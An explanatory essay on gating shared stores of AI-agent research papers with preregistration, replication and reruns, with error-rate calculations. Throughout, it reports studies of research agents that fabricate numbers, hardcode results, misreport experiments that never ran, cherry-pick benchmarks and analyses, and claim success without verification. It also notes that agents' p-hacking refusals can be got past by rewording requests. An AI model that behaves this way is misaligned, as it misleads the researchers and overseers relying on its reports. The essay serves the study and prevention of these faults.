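# Preregistration, registered reports and replication as entry checks on AI agents' research results

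## Shared stores of AI research results and the reforms that might guard them

A shared store of research results is a collection of papers, code and findings that AI agents write to, and consult when they start new work. It resembles the preprint servers where human scientists post papers before peer review, except that the authors and most of the readers are machines. Human publishing relies on authors to check their own work before anyone else sees it. An agent can finish a paper in about an hour, often before any person has read any of it, and another agent can start building on it immediately.

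Over the past two decades, researchers in several sciences, especially psychology, found that many published results did not hold up. In response, they adopted reforms such as committing to an analysis plan in advance and repeating each other's studies on new data. Any of these reforms could in principle become a gate, a check that a result must pass before it enters the store. But they were designed for human experimenters, and it is not obvious how much protection they would give when the experimenter is a program.

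### From hypothesis to write-up

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. It works in a loop in which the model proposes a step, the tools carry it out, and the output goes back to the model. A research agent applies this loop to a whole study. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) uses a fairly typical system named Agent Laboratory, which divides the work among language models with different roles and, in autonomous mode, runs without human intervention. A "PhD" agent searches for papers, summarises them, and agrees on an experimental plan with a "Postdoc" agent. Engineering agents then prepare the data and the code. A module runs the code, repairs errors, and rewrites it to raise a score that a language model assigns. Finally, a "Professor" agent and the PhD agent write the report and revise it against another automatic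 score, modelled on the reviewing criteria of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

Schmidgall and Moor built AgentRxiv as a shared store for such laboratories. When an agent uploads a paper, the server extracts the text and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. To find earlier work, an agent sends a query, which the server also converts into an embedding, and the server returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to it. Every connected laboratory can retrieve a paper as soon as an agent submits it.

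Schmidgall and Moor tested whether agents could build on their own research by having one laboratory write 40 papers in a row. The task was to raise accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by finding better ways to prompt a small model, gpt-4o mini. For each paper, the laboratory read five earlier papers from the store and five from arXiv, the preprint server that human researchers use. The best method raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2% by having it reason along several paths and combining the answers according to the confidence in each. When the laboratory could not read the earlier agent papers, its best accuracy stalled just under 74%, with little gain after about ten papers. Three laboratories that shared one store reached 79.8%, but they needed 120 papers. Each paper cost $3.11 on average.

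It is harder to tell how much of the rise is real, because the 78.2% is the highest of many noisy scores on the same 500 problems, and the best of many such scores tends to overstate the method behind it. Schmidgall and Moor also tried the winning method with gpt-4o mini on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, where it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.6%, so the method does seem to help. Averaged over five language models, however, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 itself by only one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%. The evidence that having a store helps looks stronger, since three further runs with access to earlier papers averaged 77.4%. But the store may have passed on tricks that happened to fit those 500 problems along with ideas that work in general.

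Some of the papers also contained results that did not match the experiment. The repair module, which was meant to remove errors, sometimes deleted the core of the algorithm and left a placeholder. In other cases the code printed realistic-looking accuracies generated from random numbers, or the model made up figures while writing the report. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the automatic score for reports encouraged this, because papers with higher numbers probably scored better. They inspected code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy.

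### Why an error matters more in a store

One of the failures in AgentRxiv shows how an error could spread through a shared store. Some agents planned methods that depended on temperature sampling, a setting that makes a model's answers vary between attempts. The model they had to use did not support the setting, so they removed it to get rid of the error message, then wrote the paper as if the sampling had taken place. A store's search function returns the paper to every agent with a similar question, and nothing in the text shows that the experiment never happened. Agents do build on what they find. Without any instruction to do so, AgentRxiv's laboratory combined its earlier methods and produced second versions of them. If one stored paper in ten were wrong, an agent that read five at random would meet at least one wrong paper 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

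*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes how automated research can amplify its own biases. Human science corrects itself through failed replications, disagreement and retraction over months to decades, but an automated system can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses before any such correction arrives. Once its outputs return to the literature, the next round of agents retrieves them as evidence. Chauhan estimates that a single pass through this process amplifies bias by a factor of about 2.18, the product of assumed factors for retrieval (1.4), writing (1.3) and automated evaluation (1.2). These are rough values taken from related literatures, and nobody has measured them in a working system, so the claim that bias grows deserves more weight than the estimate of how much.

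Agents can also correct a shared store by auditing it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and several physical sciences, with a standing rule that a fresh agent must review every result. The agents at first claimed certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later agent audit found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and the agents withdrew the claim. Of the old bounds, 188 survived, and a new campaign certified 203. People would have been slow to find the error, because the runs yielded 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes within weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need more than seven months to review them all, assuming three days each.

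The number of such stores is growing. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, an environment in which typically six agents choose their own questions, publish papers in an internal literature and build on each other's findings. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) reports that Harvard researchers launched ClawInstitute, where agents post and review work. The newsletter issue *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) lists MoltJournal, where agents review each other's submissions under five rules that software enforces, and a study in which 936 agents produced 936 papers. *Symposium* (2026), a framework for recording what a community's agents have done, requires that agents be able to review prior work and not merely accept it.

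### What went wrong in human science

The replication crisis is the discovery that many published findings do not reappear when other researchers repeat the studies. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*, coordinated replication efforts in psychology succeeded for between 36% and 54% of studies, with the lower figure coming from a well-known 2015 project. The effects in the new studies were often considerably smaller. In preclinical cancer research, one attempt reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies. A few cases of fraud came to light, but Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces the crisis largely to researchers' freedom to decide when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude and which outcome to analyse after seeing how each choice affected the result. Small samples and a preference for novel findings made the problem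 worse.

The p-value, a basic term in discussions of the crisis, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no real effect exists. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. The other basic terms apply to automated experiments with little change.

| Term | Meaning | Example from an automated experiment |
|---|---|---|
| p-hacking | Trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result | An agent scores the same answers under six parsing rules and reports the only rule that yields a significant gain |
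| Hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing) | Presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first | An agent notices that a prompt helps only on geometry, then writes an introduction that predicts a gain on geometry |
| Selective reporting | Leaving out experiments or outcomes that did not work | An agent tests a method on four benchmarks and writes up the two on which accuracy rose |
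| False positive rate | The chance that a test reports an effect when there is none | An agent compares a prompt with an exact copy of itself 100 times at the 5% threshold, and about five comparisons come out significant |
| Power | The chance that a test detects an effect that is real | With a separate set of 500 problems for each prompt, a true rise from 70% to 78% reaches significance about four times in five, a true rise from 70% to 73% less than one time in five |

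The fraction of positive results in a store that are true depends on the false positive rate, the power, and the share of tested hypotheses that were true. If an agent tests only false hypotheses, all its positive results will be false, however strict its threshold.

Flexibility in design and analysis is a bigger problem when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro examines research in which people run behavioural experiments on language models. Testing one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting human participants is slow and expensive enough to discourage endless attempts. In a simulation, she varied the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other defensible choices across 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none,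 or the reverse. An agent that designs its own experiments can try the same range of choices with nobody watching.

### The candidate reforms

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, design and analysis plan, with a timestamp, before seeing the data that will test the hypothesis. The idea comes from medicine, where trial registration began in the 1960s. *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, reports that many plans are vague, that researchers depart from them without saying so, and that some write the plan after the fact. Software allows a stricter version, a frozen plan, which is machine-readable and which the agent cannot change without leaving a trace.

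In a registered report, reviewers judge the study's plan before the results exist, and a journal that accepts the plan publishes the study whatever the results. The author then has much less reason to hunt for a positive result.

A held-out test checks only the finished claim, using data that the agent could not see while it developed its method. Machine learning has long relied on such tests, but their protection weakens when successive attempts are scored on the same data, as in AgentRxiv.

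The remaining candidate reforms check a finished result by repeating some of the work. A rerun executes the same code on the same data, while a replication tests the same claim on new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the same distinction, using the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability".

Suppose an agent's paper claims that a new prompt lifts accuracy from 70% to 78% on 500 problems. A rerun uses the agent's code and the same 500 problems to check whether the accuracy is again 78%. If the model made the figure up while writing the paper, the rerun will expose it. If the code itself produces a plausible accuracy from random numbers, the rerun may well return the same accuracy, because it repeats the fault. It will also confirm a gain that exists only on those 500 problems. A replication applies the method to 500 new problems of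 the same kind, where a gain that came from lucky selection should shrink or vanish. If the replicator writes new code from the paper's description, the replication can also expose the fake code.

When a rerun fails by more than random variation in the language model's answers can explain, the cause is usually a fault in the code, the data or the report. A failed replication is more ambiguous, because the new problems may be harder or the new test may have missed a small but real gain.

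Both checks are less useful when the checking agent makes the same mistake as the original agent, for instance because both run on the same language model and misread a scoring rule in the same way. Torres summarises a first-hand account from a protein design competition in which a separate reviewer agent helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

### Which results the reforms suit

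All of these reforms address claims that chance or a convenient choice of analysis could have produced. These include statistical effects, such as a finding that language models bargain harder under one instruction than another, and benchmark gains such as those on MATH-500. The reforms apply only partly to explanations. Station's agents investigate questions such as how a neural network represents time, which have no agreed score. An entry check can test the measurements behind an explanation, but whether the explanation is illuminating remains a matter of judgement. The reforms suit physical experiments well in principle, but replicating one requires a laboratory.

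Formally checked proofs need a different test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an agent writes the proof as code, and a small, auditable program verifies that every step follows logically. A proof that passes is no less valid if the agent tried a thousand others first, so preregistering the attempt would achieve nothing. The weak point is the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a formalisation in kinetic theory that Lean accepted, but whose statement was trivially true because a class of objects it referred to contained only the zero function. Torres reports a larger case from November 2026, in which the theorem in an OpenAI preprint on the speed of matrix multiplication covers circuits that may use division, but the Lean proof covers only circuits that do not.

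Something like p-hacking is possible here, since an agent can keep adjusting a definition until the statement becomes easy to prove. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention one group of agents for which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, but such a shortcut does not appear in the list, because it changes what the statement means. The entry check for a proof therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the paper. A person or an agent can make this comparison, which usually requires far less reading than the proof itself. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose rechecking a random sample of the comparisons to learn how often people and agents each get them wrong.

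## How agents' results go wrong and which check could catch each fault

The reforms that followed the replication crisis mostly assume that researchers are competent but under pressure to find something. A reliable analysis needs both the ability to apply a suitable method and the willingness to let the evidence decide the conclusion, and *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) observes that work on the crisis has usually treated the two separately. Agents can lack either one, and the two failures need different remedies. Fixing the plan in advance stops an agent from picking the most flattering of twenty analyses, but it doesn't help when the plan itself is to test a method on one tiny dataset.

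Several groups have measured these faults, mostly by giving agents a research task and comparing the finished paper with the code and logs behind it.

### Choices that flatter the result

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems: Agent Laboratory, which is the system that AgentRxiv connects, and Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2, which explores a tree of experiments and develops the most promising. Both ran on their default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced a retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the coding model in The AI Scientist v2.

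Because a language model may have memorised any public benchmark, Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for example, exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape) determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a method that predicts the label. Inventing the task also let the researchers control its difficulty and plant errors in the labels.

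To test whether the systems would cherry-pick easy benchmarks, they made 20 datasets of rising difficulty, disguised them with random five-letter names, and asked each system to choose four. Beside each name they listed the best accuracy that earlier methods had supposedly reached, which was higher for the easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 appears to have used these accuracies to choose. When the list left them out, its choices were spread about evenly across five levels of difficulty. When the list included them, the share from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, took the first four datasets on the list, whatever their order. This does not inflate accuracy on average, but it does not ensure that the benchmarks suit the question.

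The second experiment tested for data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a method during development. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score at most about 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with every flipped label. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. In 20 runs, Agent Laboratory exceeded this maximum once, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times and reported 100% in three of those runs.

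The suspicious results came from systems using only part of the supplied data or generating synthetic data, not from leakage. The papers did not always disclose this, and without that disclosure a reader would have taken the 100% for a result on the original benchmark. The experiment could also have missed real leaks. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 55% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so even with some leakage their accuracy would have stayed well below the ceiling.

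To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally defensible metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each sequence by the number of different shapes in it, from one to four, and divides the weight of the correctly labelled sequences by the total weight. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Luo and colleagues mislabelled some test sequences that contained all four shapes to push the shape-weighted score below the colour-weighted one, and mislabelled sequences with all four colours to do the reverse. A system that chose its metric after seeing the results would report whichever score was higher.

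Neither system consistently reported both accuracy measures. Agent Laboratory reported only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower score. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in about half of its runs, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, it reported neither and substituted measures such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse here, but a paper that replaces the requested metric without saying so is still hard to compare with other results in a store.

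The clearest fault was selection after the fact. Both systems run several experiments and then use an automatic judgement, the reward function, to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from a project, which ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, and recorded which one the system chose. (Validation data are what a developer may use to compare versions of a method.) They then reversed only the test accuracies, so that the experiment with the best validation accuracy now had the worst test accuracy. A system that kept its test data for a final check would choose the same experiment both times.

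Over 200 trials, Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best validation accuracy 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%, and it chose the experiment that was worst on the validation data in 49% of trials, up from none. Once the test score influences the choice, the reported accuracy becomes the best of several attempts, like the 78.2% in AgentRxiv. Part of the change could still be defended, because a method that does well on validation data and badly on test data may contain a mistake, and a careful researcher would hesitate over it.

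A reader would struggle to notice any of these faults from the finished paper alone. For each of the four faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, planting some of the faults by hand. They then asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to identify the faulty projects. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Accuracy on data leakage improved most, from 45.5% to 80%, presumably because the code shows how the agent split the data.

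Given logs and code, the model caught 78% of the faulty projects but still flagged 30% of the sound ones. In a store where one project in ten was faulty, only about 22% of its flags would be correct. This kind of audit therefore seems better suited to choosing which results to examine than to rejecting them outright. A store should collect the logs and code with every paper, because most other checks need them too.

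### Invented numbers and thin experiments

General coding agents have partly replaced purpose-built systems such as these. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 computer-science topics and only brief guidelines to three such agents: Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent attempted every topic three times, for a total of 117 papers. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its code, logs and output.

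| Fault (share of each agent's 39 papers) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings in the paper do not match the code or output | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiment departs from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues used "underpowered" more loosely than statisticians do, without calculating the chance of detecting an effect. They applied the label to papers that used one small dataset where readers would expect several, one model size where readers would expect a range, or one random seed for a result that varies from run to run. They also applied it to self-described pilot studies. A departure from the plan meant, for example, that the agent had planned a comparison with an existing method but never ran it.

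The agents differ so much that a single fault rate for "AI research" would mean little. The differences also suggest a trade-off between avoiding fabrication and planning larger studies. Codex fabricated the least, but it planned fewer than six experiments per paper, and many of its papers were explicitly small. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and finished soonest, taking about four hours per paper against 13 for Claude Code. A check for fabrication alone would favour Codex's approach and could fill a store with studies that contain no fabrication but are too small to settle anything. Faster hardware did not raise Codex's review scores, so the weakness is probably in how it designs experiments.

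Zhang and colleagues count two different things as fabrication. In one Claude Code paper, on the order in which a compiler applies its optimisations, the text reports an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the output covers only 20. Anyone who reruns the code will find the other 67 missing. In a Kimi Code paper on adapting image classifiers, the agent wrote the desired accuracies into the code, which added random variation around them to imitate separate runs. A rerun would return almost the same figures, so it wouldn't expose the fabrication.

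Code can also differ from the method a paper describes even when no numbers are invented. An audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) found 95 such mismatches across 25 papers by automated research systems. Of these, 49 involved incomplete or broken code, and in 37 the code used a different class of algorithm from the one in the paper. The remaining nine came from one system, ARC, and looked designed to mislead automated evaluation. In two ARC papers, the code read an undisclosed setting and switched between several solvers, while the text presented a single algorithm. A rerun with the same setting would confirm the score but would not correct the paper's false account of how it was achieved.

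These papers can look respectable. An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. When Zhang and colleagues used reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and logs, the average score for every author agent fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The two kinds of reviewer also differ in other ways, so faults in the code may not explain the whole drop. The human inspectors judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

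### What agents do when someone wants a result

Zhang and colleagues asked for good research without specifying a finding. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user wants a particular finding. They ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. When asked plainly to produce a significant result, both agents refused and called the request misconduct.

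The refusals depended on the wording. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), citing Asher and colleagues, reports that a request can get past them if it presents the same search as a legitimate analytical question. The paper also describes similar requests in practice, made during A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the outcomes. Some staff asked the agent whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period, or whether there were valid reasons to remove an inconvenient date. These requests occasionally succeeded.

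In a shared store, the pressure can come from an agent's standing instructions, or from an automatic score that rewards higher numbers, rather than from a person. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test of such an instruction. Claude Code and Codex analysed the same data on a hypothesis about immigration and social policy, with 20 runs per agent in each condition. In one condition, the instructions told the agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the one whose result best fitted the hypothesis.

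With the instruction, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that was significant in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But the number of runs that concluded in support of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Much of this shift seems to have come from the rule the agent used to draw a conclusion from its estimates. Without the instruction, six runs used a rule that required several separate tests to succeed, and ten conclusions quoted a rule that the agent had registered beforehand. With the instruction, each figure fell to two. Codex's estimates were similarly stable, although it more often adopted a rule that counted either of two results as support.

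A store that checked only whether the estimates were correct would have accepted these papers. The plan therefore has to specify both the statistical model and the rule for reaching a verdict, and the final paper has to apply that rule.

An agent's own caution is a poor substitute for such a rule. Caution reduces some of the worst behaviour, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that it cannot guarantee a false positive rate. An agent may refuse a request to p-hack and still choose between analyses in ways that depend on the data. The paper proposes replaying the agent's analysis and correcting the p-value for that selection.

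### Choices after the results in newer models

Newer models seem to invent results less often, though the evidence is thin. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The original papers' authors reviewed the results, and one of them, David Africa, wrote that the findings "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

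Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, although seven of 11 collaborators had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them for negative results.

The two judgements are compatible, because an agent can make choices after seeing the data without favouring a positive result. In Africa's project, on the personas that language models adopt, the agent dropped its planned main claim when an early test showed no effect. Africa also noted that the five main traits the agent studied appeared hand-picked. In the other project, the agent had to find a way to detect when data had shifted away from what a model was built for. After rejecting six approaches within 14 hours, mainly on data with artificial shifts, it wrote a paper arguing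 that no such detector could exist, a step the reviewer called "a huge leap".

An unsupported negative result may harm a store of papers as much as a false positive does. Another agent that retrieves the paper will probably skip the whole line of research, and nobody has much reason to test the claim again. Most checks against p-hacking would let the result through because they look for exaggerated effects.

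The logs also contained five cases in which a subagent (a helper that the main agent delegates work to) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five before the final draft. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent preregistered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, but its experiments were again underpowered.

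Two clean papers are too few to show that fabrication has disappeared. If Opus 4.8 still produced mismatched results in 31% of papers, as Opus 4.6 did in Zhang and colleagues' study, two papers would both be clean 48% of the time (0.69²). The agents also had far more time, a larger budget and explicit instructions to check. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5. For now, the rates from larger samples describe older models, so a store would do better to measure its own contributors than to adopt any of these figures.

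### Matching faults to checks

Each check in the table below is a strict version. The store can confirm that the frozen plan came before the results, and it compares the plan with the code, the logs and the paper. It runs the held-out test itself. Reruns start in a clean environment, and replicators write new code from the paper's description.

In practice, these checks will often be weaker. A timestamp shows when an agent registered a plan, but not whether the agent had already run the experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) considers this a basic obstacle for studies of language models, because anyone can query a released model repeatedly before registering a plan. The result of a rerun also depends on the ability of whoever performs it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that, on tasks from 54 published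 social science papers, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got the right answer 93.4% of the time and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex 62.1%. A sound paper could easily be rejected because a weak checker failed to reproduce its results.

The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets while it was still generating ideas, so a preregistered plan would have recorded the biased choice and made it look rigorous. Only a reviewer who asked why the agent had picked those datasets could have corrected the choice before the experiment ran.

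| Fault | Frozen plan | Plan review | Held-out test | Rerun | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers invented in the write-up | No: a plan contains no results | No: no results exist yet | Yes: the store computes its own score | Yes: the code does not produce the numbers | Yes, unless the invented effect happens to be real |
| Numbers written into the code | No: a plan contains no results | No: no code has run yet | Yes: the method has to make real predictions | No: the code prints much the same numbers | Yes: new code does not contain them |
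| Best of many analyses reported | Yes: the plan names the analysis | Partly: reviewers can ask for a narrower plan | Yes: luck rarely carries over to new data | No: the lucky analysis gives the same result again | Yes: luck rarely carries over to new data |
| Experiment selected by its test score | Partly: the plan can forbid it, but only the logs show whether the agent obeyed | Partly: reviewers can object if the agent will see test scores early | Yes: the agent could not select on these data | No: the selected experiment scores the same | Yes: the new data played no part in the selection |
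| Easy benchmarks chosen | No: the agent can choose them before freezing the plan | Yes: reviewers can ask for harder ones | No, if the data come from the same easy benchmark | No: the benchmark is unchanged | Partly: only if the replicator uses other benchmarks |
| Undisclosed subset or substitute data | Yes: the plan names the data | No: the substitution happens later | Yes: the store supplies the data | Partly: only if the store supplies the data named in the paper | Yes: the replicator follows the paper's description |
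| Too little data, or too few models or seeds | No: an agent can plan a small study | Yes: reviewers can ask for more before work starts | Partly: a large test set helps, but covers only the finished method | No: it repeats the same small study | Yes, if the new study is larger |
| Code does not match the described method | Partly: it reveals departures from the plan | No: the final code does not exist yet | No: the code may score well for another reason | No: the same code runs again | Yes: the new code follows the description |
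| Rule for the verdict loosened after the results | Yes: the plan states the rule | Partly: reviewers can reject a vague rule | Partly: only if the store applies its own rule | No: the estimates are unchanged | Partly: the replicator may apply the same loose rule |

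## How many false results a store admits without a gate

A gate is worth having only if the store would be clearly worse without it. A short calculation can estimate how much worse. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies this calculation to medical research. It works equally well for agents, although its inputs are less certain.

### From tested hypotheses to true results

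The share of false results that a store admits without a gate depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the tests and their false positive rate. As a running example, suppose that agents test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, with 80% power and a false positive rate of 5%. The tests detect 80 of the true hypotheses and also come out positive for 45 of the 900 false ones. A store that accepts all positive results and nothing else then holds 125 findings, of which 36% are false, even though every agent ran one honest analysis per hypothesis.

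If *p* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the general formula is:

share of true results = (power × *p*) / (power × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that a hypothesis is true after a positive result equal the odds before it times the ratio of power to the false positive rate. In the running example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and a positive result multiplies them by 16 (0.80/0.05), which gives 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%, as before.

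The share of findings that are true depends heavily on the starting share of true hypotheses, which nobody knows for a real store. If half of the hypotheses were true, 94% of the findings would be true. If only one in a hundred were true, the figure would be 14%. Agents could easily push the starting share down, because proposing another hypothesis takes them almost no effort. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just reaches significance has only about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

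Low power also reduces the share of findings that are true. With 30% power instead of 80%, the running example yields 30 true findings and the same 45 false ones, so only 40% are true. Low power is a realistic worry because many of the agents' papers that Zhang and colleagues inspected relied on one small dataset or a single random seed.

### Keeping the best of several analyses

Now suppose that an agent runs five independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports only the best one. A false hypothesis stays out of the store only if all five analyses are negative, which happens 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The other 23% produce about 204 false findings. The agent also detects nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses, since five analyses rarely all miss a real effect. Compared with one analysis per hypothesis, the store gains 20 true findings and 159 false ones, and the share of true results falls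 to 33%.

| Independent analyses per hypothesis | True findings | False findings | Share of true results | A positive result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 16 |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 52% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 33% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 22% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 831 | 11% | 1.1 |

With fifty analyses, the tests have almost no value. If a store accepted all 1,000 hypotheses without testing them, 10% of its entries would be true.

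Ioannidis derived the formula behind this table for separate research teams that study the same question. In a shared store, five agents could each honestly test the same hypotheses once and submit only positive results. The store would then hold at least one positive entry for the same 100 true and 204 false hypotheses as in the table, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with any single agent's work. The number of entries would help distinguish true hypotheses from false ones, because a true hypothesis would have four positive entries on average, while most of the 204 false ones would have only one. This helps only if agents keep testing a hypothesis after its first positive entry appears.

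Real analyses usually overlap, which reduces the number of extra false positives. An agent that analyses the same data with and without outliers will often get the same answer twice, so the second analysis adds less than a full extra chance of a false positive. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, account for this with an effective number of independent analyses. If five overlapping analyses amount to two independent ones, the share of true results is 52%, rather than the 33% expected from five independent analyses. The effective number is hard to work out from a description of the analyses, so they recommend running the whole procedure, including the selection of the best result, on data that contain no effect, and counting how often it still produces a finding.

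Agents move down the table because further attempts take so little effort. According to Vaccaro, this does less harm in machine-learning benchmarks, where fixed test sets and standard metrics limit the choices, than in behavioural experiments on language models, which are both easy to run and flexible. Ioannidis had already warned in 2005 that findings may be less likely to be true in fields where analytical methods are still experimental, with artificial intelligence methods as his example, and where researchers report only the "best" results. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, stress that a search for the best results leaves out the analyses that could have refuted the claim.

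### What measured error rates would do

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents report a finding when none exists. Four agents each received 700 months of simulated financial returns and eight possible predictors, and had to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat the historical average on later data. In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors had any relation to the returns.

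In 16% of these samples, GPT-6.1 Sol still predicted that it would beat the average. The rate was 34% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for the open-weight Qwen3-32B and 44% for GPT-6.1 Terra. A conventional statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave a false positive in 8%. The agents' rates are about what one would get by running roughly 3 to 11 independent analyses at the 5% threshold and keeping the best. Some of the excess may come from a lenient standard of evidence rather than a long search, because Liu's basic instructions set no threshold.

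When one predictor did carry a weak signal, the three commercial agents reported a gain in 57% to 84% of samples. With these rates in place of the assumed 80% and 5%, 18% to 28% of the findings in the running example would be true, compared with 44% for the conventional test.

Liu then added one sentence telling the commercial agents to claim a gain only if it would pass at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%. For Opus 5.5, detection of the real signal fell from 74% to 45%, which would give a store of about 45 true and 27 false findings. For Sol, it fell from 59% to 6%, which would leave the store nearly empty. These results come from a single simulated task, and its samples without a signal happened to contain more misleading predictors than usual. Still, they suggest that a 5% false positive rate is too optimistic for an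 agent that sets its own standard.

### Where the formula is too harsh or too lenient

The formula has been controversial since it appeared. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model made even strong studies look like weak evidence. They and Ioannidis disagreed about whether the model treats every significant result as if its p-value were close to 5%. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that his equations work with any threshold.

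For a store, this means the 64% and 33% are averages over strong and weak findings. The best of five independent analyses of a false hypothesis reaches a p-value below 0.0001 only about once in 2,000 times, so a finding that strong deserves much more trust than one with a p-value of 0.04. A stricter pass rule, or one that controls false discoveries over many submissions, would make use of this difference. The formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes this simplification, along with critics' complaints that Ioannidis's assumptions were too pessimistic. A new prompt may well have a tiny real effect, in which case it is more useful to ask how far the paper overstates it.

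However, a small p-value does not protect against invented numbers. Ioannidis accounts for such cases with a bias term, the fraction of negative results that end up as positive findings for reasons other than chance. If agents turned one negative result in ten into a positive one, the running example would give about 82 true and 131 false findings with only one analysis per hypothesis, or 39% true. Even if the tests were error-free, the same bias would add 90 false findings to the 100 true ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification.

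### Building on stored entries

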